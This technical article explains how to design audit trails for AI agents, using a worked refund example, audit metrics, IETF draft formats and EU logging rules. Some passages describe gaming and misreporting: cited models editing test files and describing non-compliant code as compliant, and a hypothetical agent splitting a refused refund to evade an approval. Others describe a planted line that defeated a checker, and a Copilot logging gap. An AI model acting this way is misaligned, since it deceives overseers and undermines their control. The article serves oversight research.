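# Audit trails for AI agents: complete records, correlation identifiers and undetected delivery failures

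## What an agent's audit trail is and how it can fail

An audit trail for an AI agent is the set of records from which someone else can later establish what the agent did, on whose authority and with what result. The idea is older than AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has long defined an audit trail, in its glossary of security terms, as a chronological record of system activities that is enough to reconstruct and examine a transaction from its start to its result. NIST defines a log as just a record of events in an organization's systems and networks, so an organization can have many logs without having enough information to reconstruct a transaction.

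An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again until the task ends. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, assembles the model's input, carries out the actions the model requests and returns the results. Each request, such as to look up an order, run a command or send a payment, is a tool call. The harness usually also writes the record of what happened. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks in *Hearsay* and found that only the harness wrote the record in all of them.

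An agent's audit trail matters because people use agents so that they don't have to watch every step. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that when the supervisor looks away, the work of checking moves into the software's permissions, records and stopping points.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability, the goal, means that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and can assign responsibility if it did not. A system is auditable when it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for that purpose. Auditing means reconstructing behavior from the evidence and judging it. The paper's central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, which it divides into five dimensions. But auditability alone is not enough. Shi and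 DiFranzo point out that accountability also needs a forum with the power to question an organization and require a correction, and a log is at most evidence before that forum.

### A refund in six events

Consider a customer-service agent at an online shop. The shop's rules require an employee to approve any refund above $50.

1. **Request.** A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for the money back.
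2. **Order lookup.** The agent queries the order database and finds that the customer paid $84.
3. **Approval request.** The agent proposes a refund of $84, and the harness puts the proposal before an employee.
4. **Approval.** The employee approves that amount for that order.
5. **Refund.** The agent calls an outside payment service, which returns $84 to the customer's card.
6. **Email.** The agent passes a task to a second agent, which emails the customer a confirmation.

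An audit record is a stored entry that describes one of these events. CSF Tools' *03.03.02* reprints NIST's minimum content for a record, which is the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome and the identities of those involved. For event 5, the record would show a refund at the payment service at 14:07:31, the harness as the source of the call, the outcome "accepted", and the identities of the agent and the customer. The shop's own rule requires more, because a reviewer also needs the refund amount and a reference to the approval.

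Besides audit trails, engineers collect metrics, performance traces and debugging logs from software like this. A metric is a number that summarizes many events, such as refunds per hour, so it doesn't record individual refunds. A performance trace follows one request through the services it touches and times each step so that engineers can find the slow one; a sample of requests is often enough for this. A debugging log holds the messages programmers thought would help them find faults, and they may delete it once the faults are found. Unlike an audit trail, none of these has to let an outsider find out, months later, why a particular customer got $84.

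A line of data can serve more than one purpose, so the test is whether the stranger can use it to answer their question. Shi and DiFranzo note that a tool history may show that a message went out without showing which user request authorized the recipient or which policy allowed it. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026), a paper on evidence for legal oversight, gives the example of a log that records only that an action occurred, when it occurred, and that the rules permitted it. According to the paper, nobody can tell from this log whether a human could have intervened, because that depends on whether someone had the authority to stop the action and enough time to do so. In the refund example, "approved: yes" doesn't show whether anyone had that authority or time.

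Public descriptions of agents also cover monitoring more often than ways to intervene. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 research papers, engineering notes and governance documents. Monitoring or traces were clearly visible in 37 of them, but only 6 clearly showed where in a run a person or a rule could still stop an action. These counts cover only what the documents disclose, and the systems themselves may have other controls.

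### From capture to review

Between the refund and the stranger's question lies an audit pipeline, and the record of event 5 has to survive all of it.

When the payment service replies that the refund went through, the harness creates the record. This step is called capture, and at this point the record exists only in the harness's memory. Sending it over the network to the central store before the agent's next step would slow the agent down, so the harness often puts it in a buffer, a waiting area in memory or on the local disk. Every few seconds, a forwarding program empties the buffer and sends the batch to the store. A well-designed forwarder keeps its own copy until the store acknowledges receipt.

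The store checks the record's format, indexes it by time, order number and other fields, and keeps it for a set period. Later, a reviewer types the order number into a search page, which returns only records that are in the store, covered by the index and open to that reviewer. A person or a program then reviews the results by comparing the refund with the approval and deciding whether the approval covers it.

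Each stage can correctly process every record it receives without detecting that others never arrived. For example, a search page's half-second response is evidence that the page is working, but not that the harness wrote a record at 14:07:31.

### Three ways to lose the refund

If the customer has the $84 but the reviewer cannot find an approved refund in the trail, three different faults could be the cause.

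In a **capture failure**, the system never records an event. For example, a harness might retry a payment call that timed out, but have recording code only on the ordinary path. A defect of this kind once left some of Microsoft 365 Copilot's file accesses out of the audit log. Dai and colleagues found another in an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sends several in one reply, or a call with an invalid argument, the harness rejects the reply and asks again, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model. The rejected calls never ran, so no executed action went unrecorded, but a reviewer who wanted to know what the model had attempted would have seen an account that looked orderly but was incomplete. Dai and colleagues noticed the omissions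 only because they kept a second log outside the harness.

In a **linking failure**, the refund and approval records are both stored, but no shared value connects them. That value is usually a correlation identifier, which the software copies into every record of the same piece of work. Without it, the reviewer has to match records by amount and time. This may work when there are few refunds, but if the shop made three refunds of $84 that afternoon and the employee approved only two, the reviewer can't tell which refund broke the rule, even though every record is present.

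A **delivery failure** occurs when the harness makes a proper record but the record never reaches the store. The machine may crash with records still in the buffer, the forwarder's password may expire, or the store may reject a batch because of a badly formatted date. Microsoft lost some of its customers' security logs in 2024 because of a fault in this part of the pipeline.

The three failures have different remedies. After a linking failure, the evidence exists, and patiently matching the records may recover the connection. After a delivery failure, a copy may survive on the machine that made the record, if someone looks before the disk is overwritten. After a capture failure, the shop has no record of its own to recover, so the reviewer depends on another party's records, in this case the payment service's.

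*SherAgent* (2026), a paper on tracing attacks through security logs, classifies gaps in the evidence by whether the investigator lacks relationships, entities or attributes. These categories do not map neatly onto causes. A relationship may be missing because someone filtered or merged logs too aggressively, because nobody collected a device's logs, or because an attacker removed the evidence. An auditor who finds no link between the approval and the refund therefore still has to find out why it is missing.

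Faults can also combine, as in a teaching case that Zhao (2026) constructs in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. An agent sends emails that each need a person's prior approval. For one email, the agent's log lacks both the correlation identifier and any reference to an approval, and the approval server's log for that hour disappeared in a storage migration. Zhao's verdict on that email is "undecidable", and the lost log is a separate finding. Reporting a breach would be an error, because the approval may have been given even though no surviving record shows it.

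### Why nobody notices

Auditors classify controls by when they act. *Strengthening New Jersey Agencies* (2026), from the New Jersey Office of the State Comptroller, defines preventive controls as those that stop a problem before it starts, detective controls as those that identify it afterwards, and corrective controls as those that fix it and its cause. In its purchasing example, a supervisor approves the purchase beforehand, accounting staff compare the order, invoice and delivery records before they pay, and someone follows up any discrepancy. In the refund, events 3 and 4 are the preventive control. The audit trail is a detective control, and Packt, a publisher of computing textbooks, gives audit logs as an example of one.

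If the approval screen jams, refunds stop and customers complain within hours. If it instead lets every refund through, customers will not complain. The failure of a detective control does not normally cause a visible disruption, because the control usually finds nothing even when it works. Suppose the shop searches every morning for refunds above $50 that lack an approval, and the search returns zero rows. Every refund may have had an approval, or the refund records may have stopped arriving in March. The result looks the same in both cases, and the more honest the employees are, the longer the search will have been returning zero rows. A silent control failure occurs when a safeguard has stopped working and the people who rely on it see no sign of this.

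Zhao proves that the log alone cannot resolve this ambiguity by comparing two possible histories of one month. In one, an agent sent emails *a* and *b*, both with valid approvals. In the other, it also sent *c* without approval and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both histories, so any rule that reads only the log must return the same verdict for both. Since "supported" would be wrong if *c* was sent and "contradicted" would be wrong if it was not, a rule that never errs can only answer "undecidable". Nian and colleagues have the same problem when they try to measure how many phases of a run a record covers, because their measure cannot by itself distinguish a phase that did not occur from one that occurred without a record. They suggest explicit markers at the start and end of each phase and leave the measurement as an open problem.

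An unnoticed logging fault is equivalent to what Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) calls an "undetected" dangerous failure in industrial plant, one that the diagnostics do not reveal. The HSE warns that the probability of such a failure having occurred grows until somebody finds and repairs it. In the simplest model, faults arrive at a constant rate λ, and the chance that the safeguard is already broken after time *t* is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). If a refund log breaks on average once in two years and nobody checks it for a year, the chance that it is broken by the end of that year is about 39 percent. If somebody checks it every month and makes any needed repair, the chance just before each check is about 4 percent. These figures are only an illustration, because logging faults tend to come with software updates and changed settings rather than at random.

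The gap can do harm before any audit. Suppose the payment service's reply never reaches the harness and no record of the call survives. The operator does not know whether the $84 was paid, and retrying may pay it twice. *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks* (2026), which covers agents that manage network services, treats such missing evidence as a failure in its own right, because the system lacks the records it needs to justify, recover or safely complete its actions. One remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same across retries so that the receiving service carries out the request only once.

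### What agents add to the problem

All of this could happen to an ordinary refund program. But a conventional program follows steps set by its programmers, so an auditor knows which records to expect and can notice when one is missing. An agent may look up the order twice, or not at all, or try another tool when one rejects its request. Nian and colleagues describe an agent whose record shows a query of customer data followed by an email. The record omits that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked it, and that a person approved a modified version on the second attempt. An auditor cannot tell from this record whether the run was clean or a retry got around the policy.

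Agents also act through accounts that belong to others. When the agent makes a refund, the request reaches the payment service under the shop's account, and a refund that an employee makes by hand may arrive under the same one. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine warns that shared service accounts and borrowed user tokens make it difficult to attribute an action to a particular agent. In Zhao's case, the mail gateway shows four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's log holds only three. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that isn't logged, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account.

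When one agent delegates a task to another, investigators have a longer chain to trace. In event 6 the second agent sends the email, and if the mail log identifies only that agent, an investigator can't use it to find the agent that delegated the task. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls for a record of every such handover that includes the calling agent's identity, the task, the authorization token, the time and the outcome. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents, responsible for keeping these records consistent across agents and companies.

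An audit trail can also grow too large for a reviewer to read unaided. Infosecurity Magazine, citing an independent investigation, reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board during an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026. Agents are also doing more that changes something. In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report that the share of tools used by agents that edit files, run code or move money rose from 27 percent in November 2024 to 65 percent in February 2026. They think a bank that logged every model call, reasoning step and tool call would face impractical costs, and that much of the data would sit with other companies that do not share it. They advise firms to record at a useful level of detail and spend the most on agents that can do the most damage, so that a loan-checking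 agent gets closer attention than one that summarizes meeting notes.

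## Choosing which events and fields to record

The shop has to decide what its audit trail will contain long before anyone asks about the refund. If it records too little, it won't be able to answer some later question, but recording everything creates a database of customers' private messages that it has to pay to store and protect. A good way to start is to list the questions an auditor will have to answer, because each one requires particular events and fields.

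### Five questions and their metrics

Nian and colleagues work backwards from the verdict an auditor should be able to give, which they write as V = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*). The action under audit is *s*, its context is *c*, *ν* is the finding that it complied with or violated a stated policy, *r* is whoever or whatever was responsible, and *σ* is the protection of the record against later changes. Each element corresponds to one of the paper's five dimensions of auditability, and each dimension has two metrics.

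*Action recoverability* concerns what happened, counting only actions that bear on a policy, such as tool calls, file changes, approvals and handovers to another agent. Coverage is the share of these actions that have at least a partial record. Fidelity is the share of an action's required fields that an auditor can recover, averaged over the actions that have a record.

Suppose the shop's agent takes 20 such actions in a morning and the trail holds records of 18. Coverage is 18/20 = 0.90. Each action needs 8 fields. Twelve of the records have all 8 and the other six have only 6, so fidelity is (12 × 1 + 6 × 0.75)/18 = 16.5/18, or about 0.92. Fidelity leaves out the two actions without a record. Counting those, the trail holds 132 of the 160 required fields, or 82.5 percent. An auditor needs both metrics, since a log that records only that a tool ran can have perfect coverage and almost no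 fidelity.

The paper's metric for context, *lifecycle coverage*, is the share of a run's segments that an auditor can identify from the record. A segment is a stretch of consecutive steps in the same phase. A second metric, the gap burden, is the total number of steps in the missing segments. Suppose a refund run has seven segments (order lookup, approval request, approval, first payment attempt, retries, handover and email) and the record omits the retries. Lifecycle coverage is 6/7, or 0.86, whether the harness retried once or 40 times, but the gap burden rises from 1 step to 40.

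*Policy checkability* concerns whether an auditor can mechanically apply a rule to the record and get an answer. Each rule returns "comply", "violate" or ⊥ (undecidable from this record). Suppose the shop has five rules: refunds above $50 need approval, no refund may exceed the price paid, an order gets at most one refund, the money goes back to the original card, and the confirmation goes to the email address on the order. If the email records omit the recipient, the last rule returns ⊥, and the share of decidable rules is 4/5 = 0.80.

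That score covers only the records that exist. If one of the two unrecorded actions was a second refund for the kettle, the auditor would see one refund for the order and wrongly conclude that the shop had followed its rule.

The other metric for this dimension is the delay between a violation and the earliest moment the record reveals it. If the agent makes an unapproved refund at 14:07 and the store receives approval records in a nightly batch at 02:00, nobody can tell for almost twelve hours that the approval is missing. The framework covers only rules a program can check. A rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer depends on the meaning of a text, and the paper leaves such rules as an open problem.

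The main metric for *responsibility attribution* is the share of actions for which the record shows the whole chain, from the immediate executor back to the person or organization that started the work. The second is the average length of chain that an auditor can recover. The confirmation email has a chain of three: the second agent, the first agent and the shop. If a mail log identifies only the second agent, the chain is incomplete and its recovered length is 1.

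*Evidence integrity* concerns whether the auditor can trust the record, and the paper grades it on four levels. At level 0, someone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace. At level 1, the store accepts new entries, but no one can delete or reorder old ones. Level 2 adds a hash chain, in which each record contains a digest of the previous one. At level 3, digital signatures let an outsider verify the records without relying on the system that produced them. The second metric is the time verification takes.

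Under the paper's definition, a run is auditable when seven of the ten metrics meet thresholds the organization sets. The remaining three (detection delay, average chain length and verification time) describe how good or burdensome an audit would be. The authors give no guidance on where to set the thresholds, and they have not yet measured all five dimensions on one deployed system. A shop that adopts the metrics should compute them separately for each type of action, because coverage of 0.90 may be tolerable if both missing actions were order lookups but is serious if both were refunds.

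The paper argues that five dimensions are enough because other candidates are either part of one of the five or external constraints on the design. For example, detection delay already measures timeliness, while privacy restricts how an organization may collect evidence. The paper offers no formal proof that the list is complete.

### What one missing field can do

Let π be a rule that needs a set of fields *F*. Nian and colleagues also prove that π returns ⊥ if some field in *F* is absent from every record that could help to decide π, including the records of approval steps. This follows directly from the definition, because deciding π requires every field in *F*.

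The paper acknowledges that this is not a deep result. The result matters in practice because the number of records makes no difference. If neither the refund records nor the approval records show which approval belongs to which refund, a million of them can't establish that refunds above $50 had approval.

The proposition applies only to a field missing from every record, so a field missing from some records needs a separate check. Suppose the six incomplete records in the morning's work are refunds without an approval reference. The other refund records contain that field, so the proposition doesn't apply, but the auditor still can't clear those six refunds. The auditor can find a violation from one documented breach, but needs the required fields for every refund to find compliance.

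Nian and colleagues point out that later analysis cannot restore a field that left no trace in the surviving material, and that signing old records now cannot show whether someone changed them earlier. If the shop adds an approval reference to its format in June, it still cannot check May's refunds for approval. It should therefore test the format before launch. For each rule, someone lists the fields it needs, finds the record that will supply each one, and then tries to decide an invented case from the records alone.

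### Events and fields for the refund

Applied to event 5, in which the agent calls the payment service, the five questions lead to a list like this one.

| Field | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Record identifier and event type | 5181, "refund" | What happened? |
| Time sent and time answered | 14:07:29 and 14:07:31 UTC | When, and in what order? |
| Source of the call and service acted on | harness, payment service | Where did it happen? |
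| Order number, amount and currency | 20417, 84.00, USD | What happened, and was the amount within the rules? |
| Outcome and the payment service's own reference | "accepted", PS-66120 | Did the money move, and where is the other party's record? |
| Attempt number and idempotency key | 2, K-903 | Was this a repeat of an earlier call? |
| Run identifier and preceding record | 7732, 5180 | In what context did it happen? |
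| Approval reference | 5176 | Did the refund comply? |
| Policy and version | refund policy, version 12 | Which rules applied at the time? |
| Model, harness and configuration versions | exact version of each | What was running? |
| Agent, account used and principal | agent A, shop payment account, the shop | Who was responsible? |
| Component that wrote the record | harness | How independent is the evidence? |
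| Digest of the previous record, and signature | two long strings | Has anyone changed the record? |

An employee's approval of a refund needs its own record. The record should contain the employee's identifier, the order and amount shown on the employee's screen, the decision, the times at which the request appeared and the employee answered it, and the highest amount the employee had authority to approve. A reviewer can then check whether the employee had the necessary authority and had time to consider the refund, which an entry of "approved: yes" does not show.

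A trail that contains only successful actions gives a misleading account of the agent's work. Suppose the agent proposes a refund of $84, the employee refuses, and the agent then makes two refunds of $42. Each refund is below the $50 limit and complies with the approval rule. The auditor needs the record of the refusal to see that the agent got around the employee's decision. The trail should include refusals from every source: the employee, an automatic policy check, the payment service and the model itself. *Decision Records* (2026), a technical proposal for agent systems, calls for a signed record at the moment of each authorization decision, whether allow or deny.

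Failed attempts and retries also need individual records. When a payment call times out, the payment may still have gone through, so "unknown" is a more accurate outcome to record than "failed". The harness can add a later record with the actual outcome after checking with the payment service. If the first attempt and the retry carry the same idempotency key, a reviewer can see that they were two requests for one payment.

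Version fields matter because an audit may take place long after the rules and software have changed. If the shop raised its approval limit from $50 to $100 in June, an unapproved refund of $84 violated the policy in May but complied with it in July. Each record therefore has to identify the version of the policy in force at the time, as well as the versions of the model, its instructions, its tools and the harness settings. The shop can store each configuration once and put only its version number in the records, provided it keeps old configurations as long as the records that refer to them.

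### Two proposed formats

Several people have proposed common formats to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone may submit a proposal as an Internet-Draft, which expires after six months unless the author renews it. The two proposals below are individual drafts that the IETF has not endorsed.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, March 2026) defined a record format with 11 mandatory fields. Every record has an identifier, a time, the agent's identifier and version, a session identifier, an action type, details of the action, an outcome, a trust level, and the preceding record's identifier and digest. The trust level refers to an identity scheme from another of Sharif's drafts. The action type is tool call, tool response, decision, delegation, escalation, error or lifecycle event, such as the start of a session. The outcome is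 success, failure, timeout, denied or escalated.

Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose four types of record based on the relationships an auditor has to trace. Interaction records hold prompts, responses, approvals and refusals. Action records describe an operation at the point where it took effect. Delegation records show who gave which authority to whom and with what limits. Authorization transition records show how permissions changed during a run. A shared identifier links all four.

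| Question | Sharif's mandatory fields | Kühlewind and Birkholz's records |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Time, action type, details, outcome | Action record with time, target service and operation |
| In what context? | Session and preceding record | Shared trace identifier, reference to the prompting event, interaction records |
| Did it comply? | Outcome only; policy reference optional | Permission in force, and each change to it |
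| Who was responsible? | Agent identifier and version, trust level | Acting party, party it acts for, delegation chain |
| Can the auditor trust it? | Digest of the preceding record | Optional attestation and registration in an independent log |

The rule on refunds above $50 shows where each proposal falls short. Sharif's format requires the details of a tool call to include the tool's name and a digest of the parameters, so the mandatory fields never show the amount in readable form. In his worked example of a £500 transfer, the amount appears in an optional field for an action's estimated cost, which is attached to the decision to pay rather than to the payment. The employee's approval has no obvious place either. An escalation record shows that the agent asked a person, and an optional field covers a person who intervened in or overrode an action, but none of the seven record types is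 for a person's answer. A trail with only the mandatory fields would conform to the draft, but nobody could tell from it whether a refund followed the shop's most important rule.

Kühlewind and Birkholz handle the approval better. Their example of an authorization transition shows an agent that can only read a calendar until a user approves it to read and write. For the kettle, the same kind of record could show a permission to refund order 20417 up to $84, with the employee as the source. But their sample action record has no amount, outcome, model version or policy version. They present the samples as illustrations, leave the exact formats to later specifications, and expect the service at the other end to record the outcome. A shop that builds its trail now could combine their four record types with the other draft's explicit outcomes, and add the amount, the approval reference and the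 versions.

Both drafts now have newer versions. In August, Sharif added a twelfth mandatory field, which shows whether the recorder wrote the entry before, during or after the action. People who had built software on the March version had pointed out that a log written entirely afterwards could conform yet provide no evidence that a policy check had stopped anything. For high-risk systems, the new version requires a record before any action that moves money and expects another after it that refers to the first. It also offers nine codes for the reason behind a denial, such as a missing permission or a revoked agent. None of them covers a refusal by a person, so the shop would have to define its own code.

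Kühlewind and Birkholz published their first version in May and kept the four types in the September revision. The revision adds a case in which a traveller asks for a cheap flight and receives a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Three agents take part, one each for the traveller, a booking agency and an airline. Without records that connect the request, the handovers and the booking, the traveller can't tell which agent caused the error.

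The choice of record types remains open. *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), another draft, has its own five audit types. In *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026) define a format only for conversations. Kühlewind and Birkholz name this format as their main candidate for dialogue between users and agents.

### Full content or a digest

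The field list doesn't specify whether the trail should contain the actual text of the email, the customer's message and the model's input. It could instead store a digest, a short value computed from the data. Sharif prescribes SHA-256, a function that turns an input of any length into 64 characters. Changing a single comma produces a different digest, and there is no practical way to calculate the input directly from the digest.

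Sharif bans raw inputs and outputs from audit records and requires digests in their place. Someone who steals records that hold only digests does not get the customers' messages. Kühlewind and Birkholz also recommend digests for the outputs of tool calls and, where the record has to include the content, suggest encrypting it so that only a particular auditor can read it.

A digest cannot show what the agent sent. If the customer claims that the confirmation email promised $94, the reviewer can't read the actual amount from the digest. The digest can only confirm that a copy from elsewhere is identical to the original. That requires a surviving copy, and both sides must write the data in exactly the same way, because the digest of "84" differs from the digest of "84.00".

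A plain digest does not reliably hide the content either. Refund amounts from $0.01 to $10,000.00 have only a million possible values. Someone who obtains the digest of an amount can compute all million digests and look for a match, which takes about ten seconds at Sharif's estimate of about 0.01 milliseconds per digest. A digest protects the original data only if the content is too unpredictable to guess, so the claim in his August revision that nobody can recover the data from a content digest is too broad. A digest of several parameters together is harder to guess, unless the others are known. For example, including the order number adds no protection if the same record also contains it in readable form.

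A keyed digest prevents this attack. The harness combines the data with a secret key, usually by a standard method called HMAC, so an attacker without the key cannot test a guess. The shop has to keep the key away from people who can search the trail. Identical inputs still give identical digests under the same key, so an observer could notice that two refunds were for the same amount. Adding a fresh random value to each input prevents this, and the shop can store that value next to the original content. These measures make verification harder because an outside auditor needs the key and any random value, and if the shop loses them, the digest is useless as evidence.

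For most organizations, the practical approach is to split the material between the audit trail and a separate content store. The refund's amount, order number, outcome and approval reference belong in the trail in readable form, because the shop's rules depend on them. The emails, customer messages and model inputs go into the content store, which has tighter access and a shorter retention period. Each audit record holds a reference to its content and a keyed digest of it. The card number belongs in neither place, since the payment service's reference is enough to find the transaction. Both drafts allow this separation. Sharif requires it for anyone who keeps raw data for debugging, and Kühlewind and Birkholz want later specifications to permit records that hold only a digest while the conversation is stored elsewhere.

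Identifiers can reveal information even when the trail contains no text. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that companies can track a user through an identifier that stays with a task as it passes between them. The links between records also show roughly how large the task was, how the work was divided and who took part. They suggest encrypting identifiers for the auditor, using a different identifier for each service, or replacing the delegation chain at the company's boundary with a value that only the company can decode.

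### Deletion and cost

A customer may later ask the shop to erase their personal data. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people this right, with exceptions that include data the law requires the organization to keep and data it needs for legal claims. The shop may therefore have to delete the customer's message but keep the accounting details of the refund.

Deleting a record from a hash chain breaks the link to the next record. Sharif's solution is to replace the deleted record with a "tombstone" that keeps its identifier, time and links and gives the reason for the deletion. The tombstone contains the original record's digest, so that a program checking the chain can accept the change. The August revision recommends that the tombstone also keep any digest of the full content, as proof that the content once existed. That digest has no key, so if the content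 was short or predictable, someone may be able to guess what the shop erased. Sharif tells organizations to treat hashed personal data as subject to erasure requests.

Separate storage avoids much of this difficulty. The shop deletes the email and its random value from the content store. The audit record never contained either, so it stays in the chain unchanged. Nian and colleagues list redaction, restricted disclosure and cryptographic techniques as plausible ways to reconcile detailed records with data protection, but they do not establish which preserve enough detail for an audit.

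Structured records take up little space. Sharif estimates 500 to 800 bytes for a record with only the mandatory fields and up to 2,000 bytes with optional ones. At 10,000 records a day, a year's trail takes 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes, which compression typically reduces to between a tenth and a fifth of that size.

Full content takes far more space, because a harness usually sends the whole conversation to the model again at every step. If each call carries 200 kilobytes of text, 10,000 calls a day produce 730 gigabytes a year, about a hundred times Sharif's upper estimate. Most of that text is repeated, so a content store can save each message once and the records can refer to it. Text of that size would also exceed the limit of 64 kilobytes per audit record that Sharif recommends. Sharif requires validators to reject any record above 256 kilobytes.

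Recording delays the agent only slightly. Nian and colleagues report on Aegis, a firewall developed by members of their group that checks each tool call before it runs and records the tool's name, full arguments, output, time and policy decision. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Time and disk space are therefore weak reasons to omit fields from the record of a refund. Privacy and the work of protecting and searching free text are better reasons to limit the text that accompanies the record. The shop might keep the full content for refunds and approvals, and only structured records for order lookups.

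### What the rules require

The EU AI Act requires logging for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes those used for hiring, credit scoring and the safety of certain products. An agent that issues refunds for broken kettles would probably fall outside this category.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, monitor it after its sale, and supervise its operation. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the period of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. Providers of all other high-risk systems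 must work out which events and fields serve the stated purposes.

Article 19 sets retention rules for providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market under their name, and Article 26(6) sets them for deployers, the organizations that use it. Each must keep the automatically generated logs under its control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. A company that buys an agent from a vendor therefore has its own duty to keep the logs it controls. Sharif recommends 12 months for high-risk systems, to allow for audit cycles and investigations.

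Both versions of Sharif's draft give an outdated start date for these duties, August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the Act, moves the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety legislation. Sharif also attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12 and presents the list for biometric systems as if it applied to all high-risk systems, so his compliance checklist is no substitute for the Act itself.

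The main reference for US federal agencies is SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. Its control AU-3 requires the minimum record content described earlier. One enhancement lets an organization specify further fields, and another limits personal information in the records to the elements identified in a privacy risk assessment. Organizations set their own retention period under a separate control, AU-11. AU-3 does not include approval references, policy versions or model versions, so the shop could satisfy it and still be unable to show that the $84 refund had approval.

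ISO and IEC have been preparing a standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970. By 2025 it had reached the draft stage, in which national standards bodies comment and vote on the text. A final edition may have appeared since, so it is worth checking for one before relying on the standard. Sharif's August revision mistakenly describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a 2023 standard on the life cycle of AI systems, which is the subject of ISO/IEC 5338.

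The legal minimum retention period may be shorter than the period in which people ask about a record. If the shop deletes its records after six months and a customer disputes a refund in the eighth, even a complete record of that refund will be gone. The shop should therefore base the retention period on the latest date at which a customer, an accountant or a court might ask. It can keep the amount and the approval for that long even if it deletes the conversation much earlier.

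## Choosing where the record is made

A complete list of fields doesn't help if the event bypasses the software that fills them in. The kettle refund could be recorded at five capture points between the model's request to refund $84 and the money's arrival on the customer's card. The table shows what a record made at each point would contain, given that the first payment call timed out and the refund went through on the second attempt.

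| Capture point | What it would hold | What it would lack |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | A sentence in its final message, such as "I refunded $84 after approval" | Times, attempts, reference numbers and any assurance that the sentence is true |
| Harness | Both attempts, order 20417, $84.00, approval 5176, run 7732 and the reply with reference PS-66120 | Payments made outside the harness, and later events at the payment service |
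| Gateway | The call's arguments, the policy decision, the time and the reply | The reason for the call, and usually the chain of delegation behind it |
| Operating system | A program on the agent's machine contacted the payment service at 14:07:29 and sent about 2 kilobytes | The amount, order and approval |
| Payment service | PS-66120, $84.00 to the customer's card, idempotency key K-903, the shop's account | The approval, the agent's identity and any attempt that never arrived |

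### The agent's own account

The simplest method is to have the agent keep its own log. A developer instructs the model to note every refund, or gives it a logging tool. Either way, this adds only a few words of generated text. But a refund the model doesn't log has no record, and the mistake that caused a bad refund can also make its record wrong. For example, a model that confuses two orders will refund the wrong one and record it as the right one.

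Models also leave out things that reflect badly on their work. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested models on programming tasks in which passing the tests conflicted with following the written specification. Some models cheated, for example by editing the test file against instructions. They clearly explained the conflict to the user in fewer than a third of these episodes, and in more than a fifth they described code that broke the specification as if it followed it. The experiment was built to provoke cheating, and one sentence stating the rule stopped it in every model, so the shop can't use the results to estimate how often its own agent will misbehave. But a reviewer who relied on the models' own reports would have missed most of the cheating.

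An agent's account can be wrong even when the agent hasn't cheated. During a long run, the harness replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary to make the rest fit into the model's input. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a test in which such summaries kept an average of 17 percent of the user's constraints. If an employee refused a refund early in the run, the agent may write its final report from a summary that no longer mentions the refusal.

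Outsiders can also influence the text. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study of a simple checker that searched the text returned by tools to find where data came from. One planted line defeated the checker in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Matching each result to a call the harness had issued prevented this.

For these reasons, Shah and Kathrotia have the harness's code write the record at the moment of the action, to a store the agent cannot modify. The harness must also copy the model's tool call word for word, because the call shows what the model requested. But the record's existence and its account of the result should not depend on what the model reports. The agent's explanation is also worth keeping if it is labeled as the agent's claim. The reviewer needs both the explanation and the result if, for example, the confirmation email promises $94 and the payment service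 shows a refund of $84.

### The Microsoft 365 Copilot defect

What a log records can depend on a model's answer without the log's users knowing. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant in Microsoft's office software, reads an organization's files to answer questions. According to Microsoft's documentation, the audit record of each exchange includes references to all the files, emails and other resources that Copilot accessed for the answer.

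On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio found that Copilot sometimes read and summarized a file without the audit log showing the access. The way the user phrased the request was enough to cause this, so an employee could have read confidential files through Copilot without leaving the usual trace. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Korman explains that he noticed the log was unreliable while trying to generate entries to test a product. He concludes that ordinary users could trigger the defect by accident.

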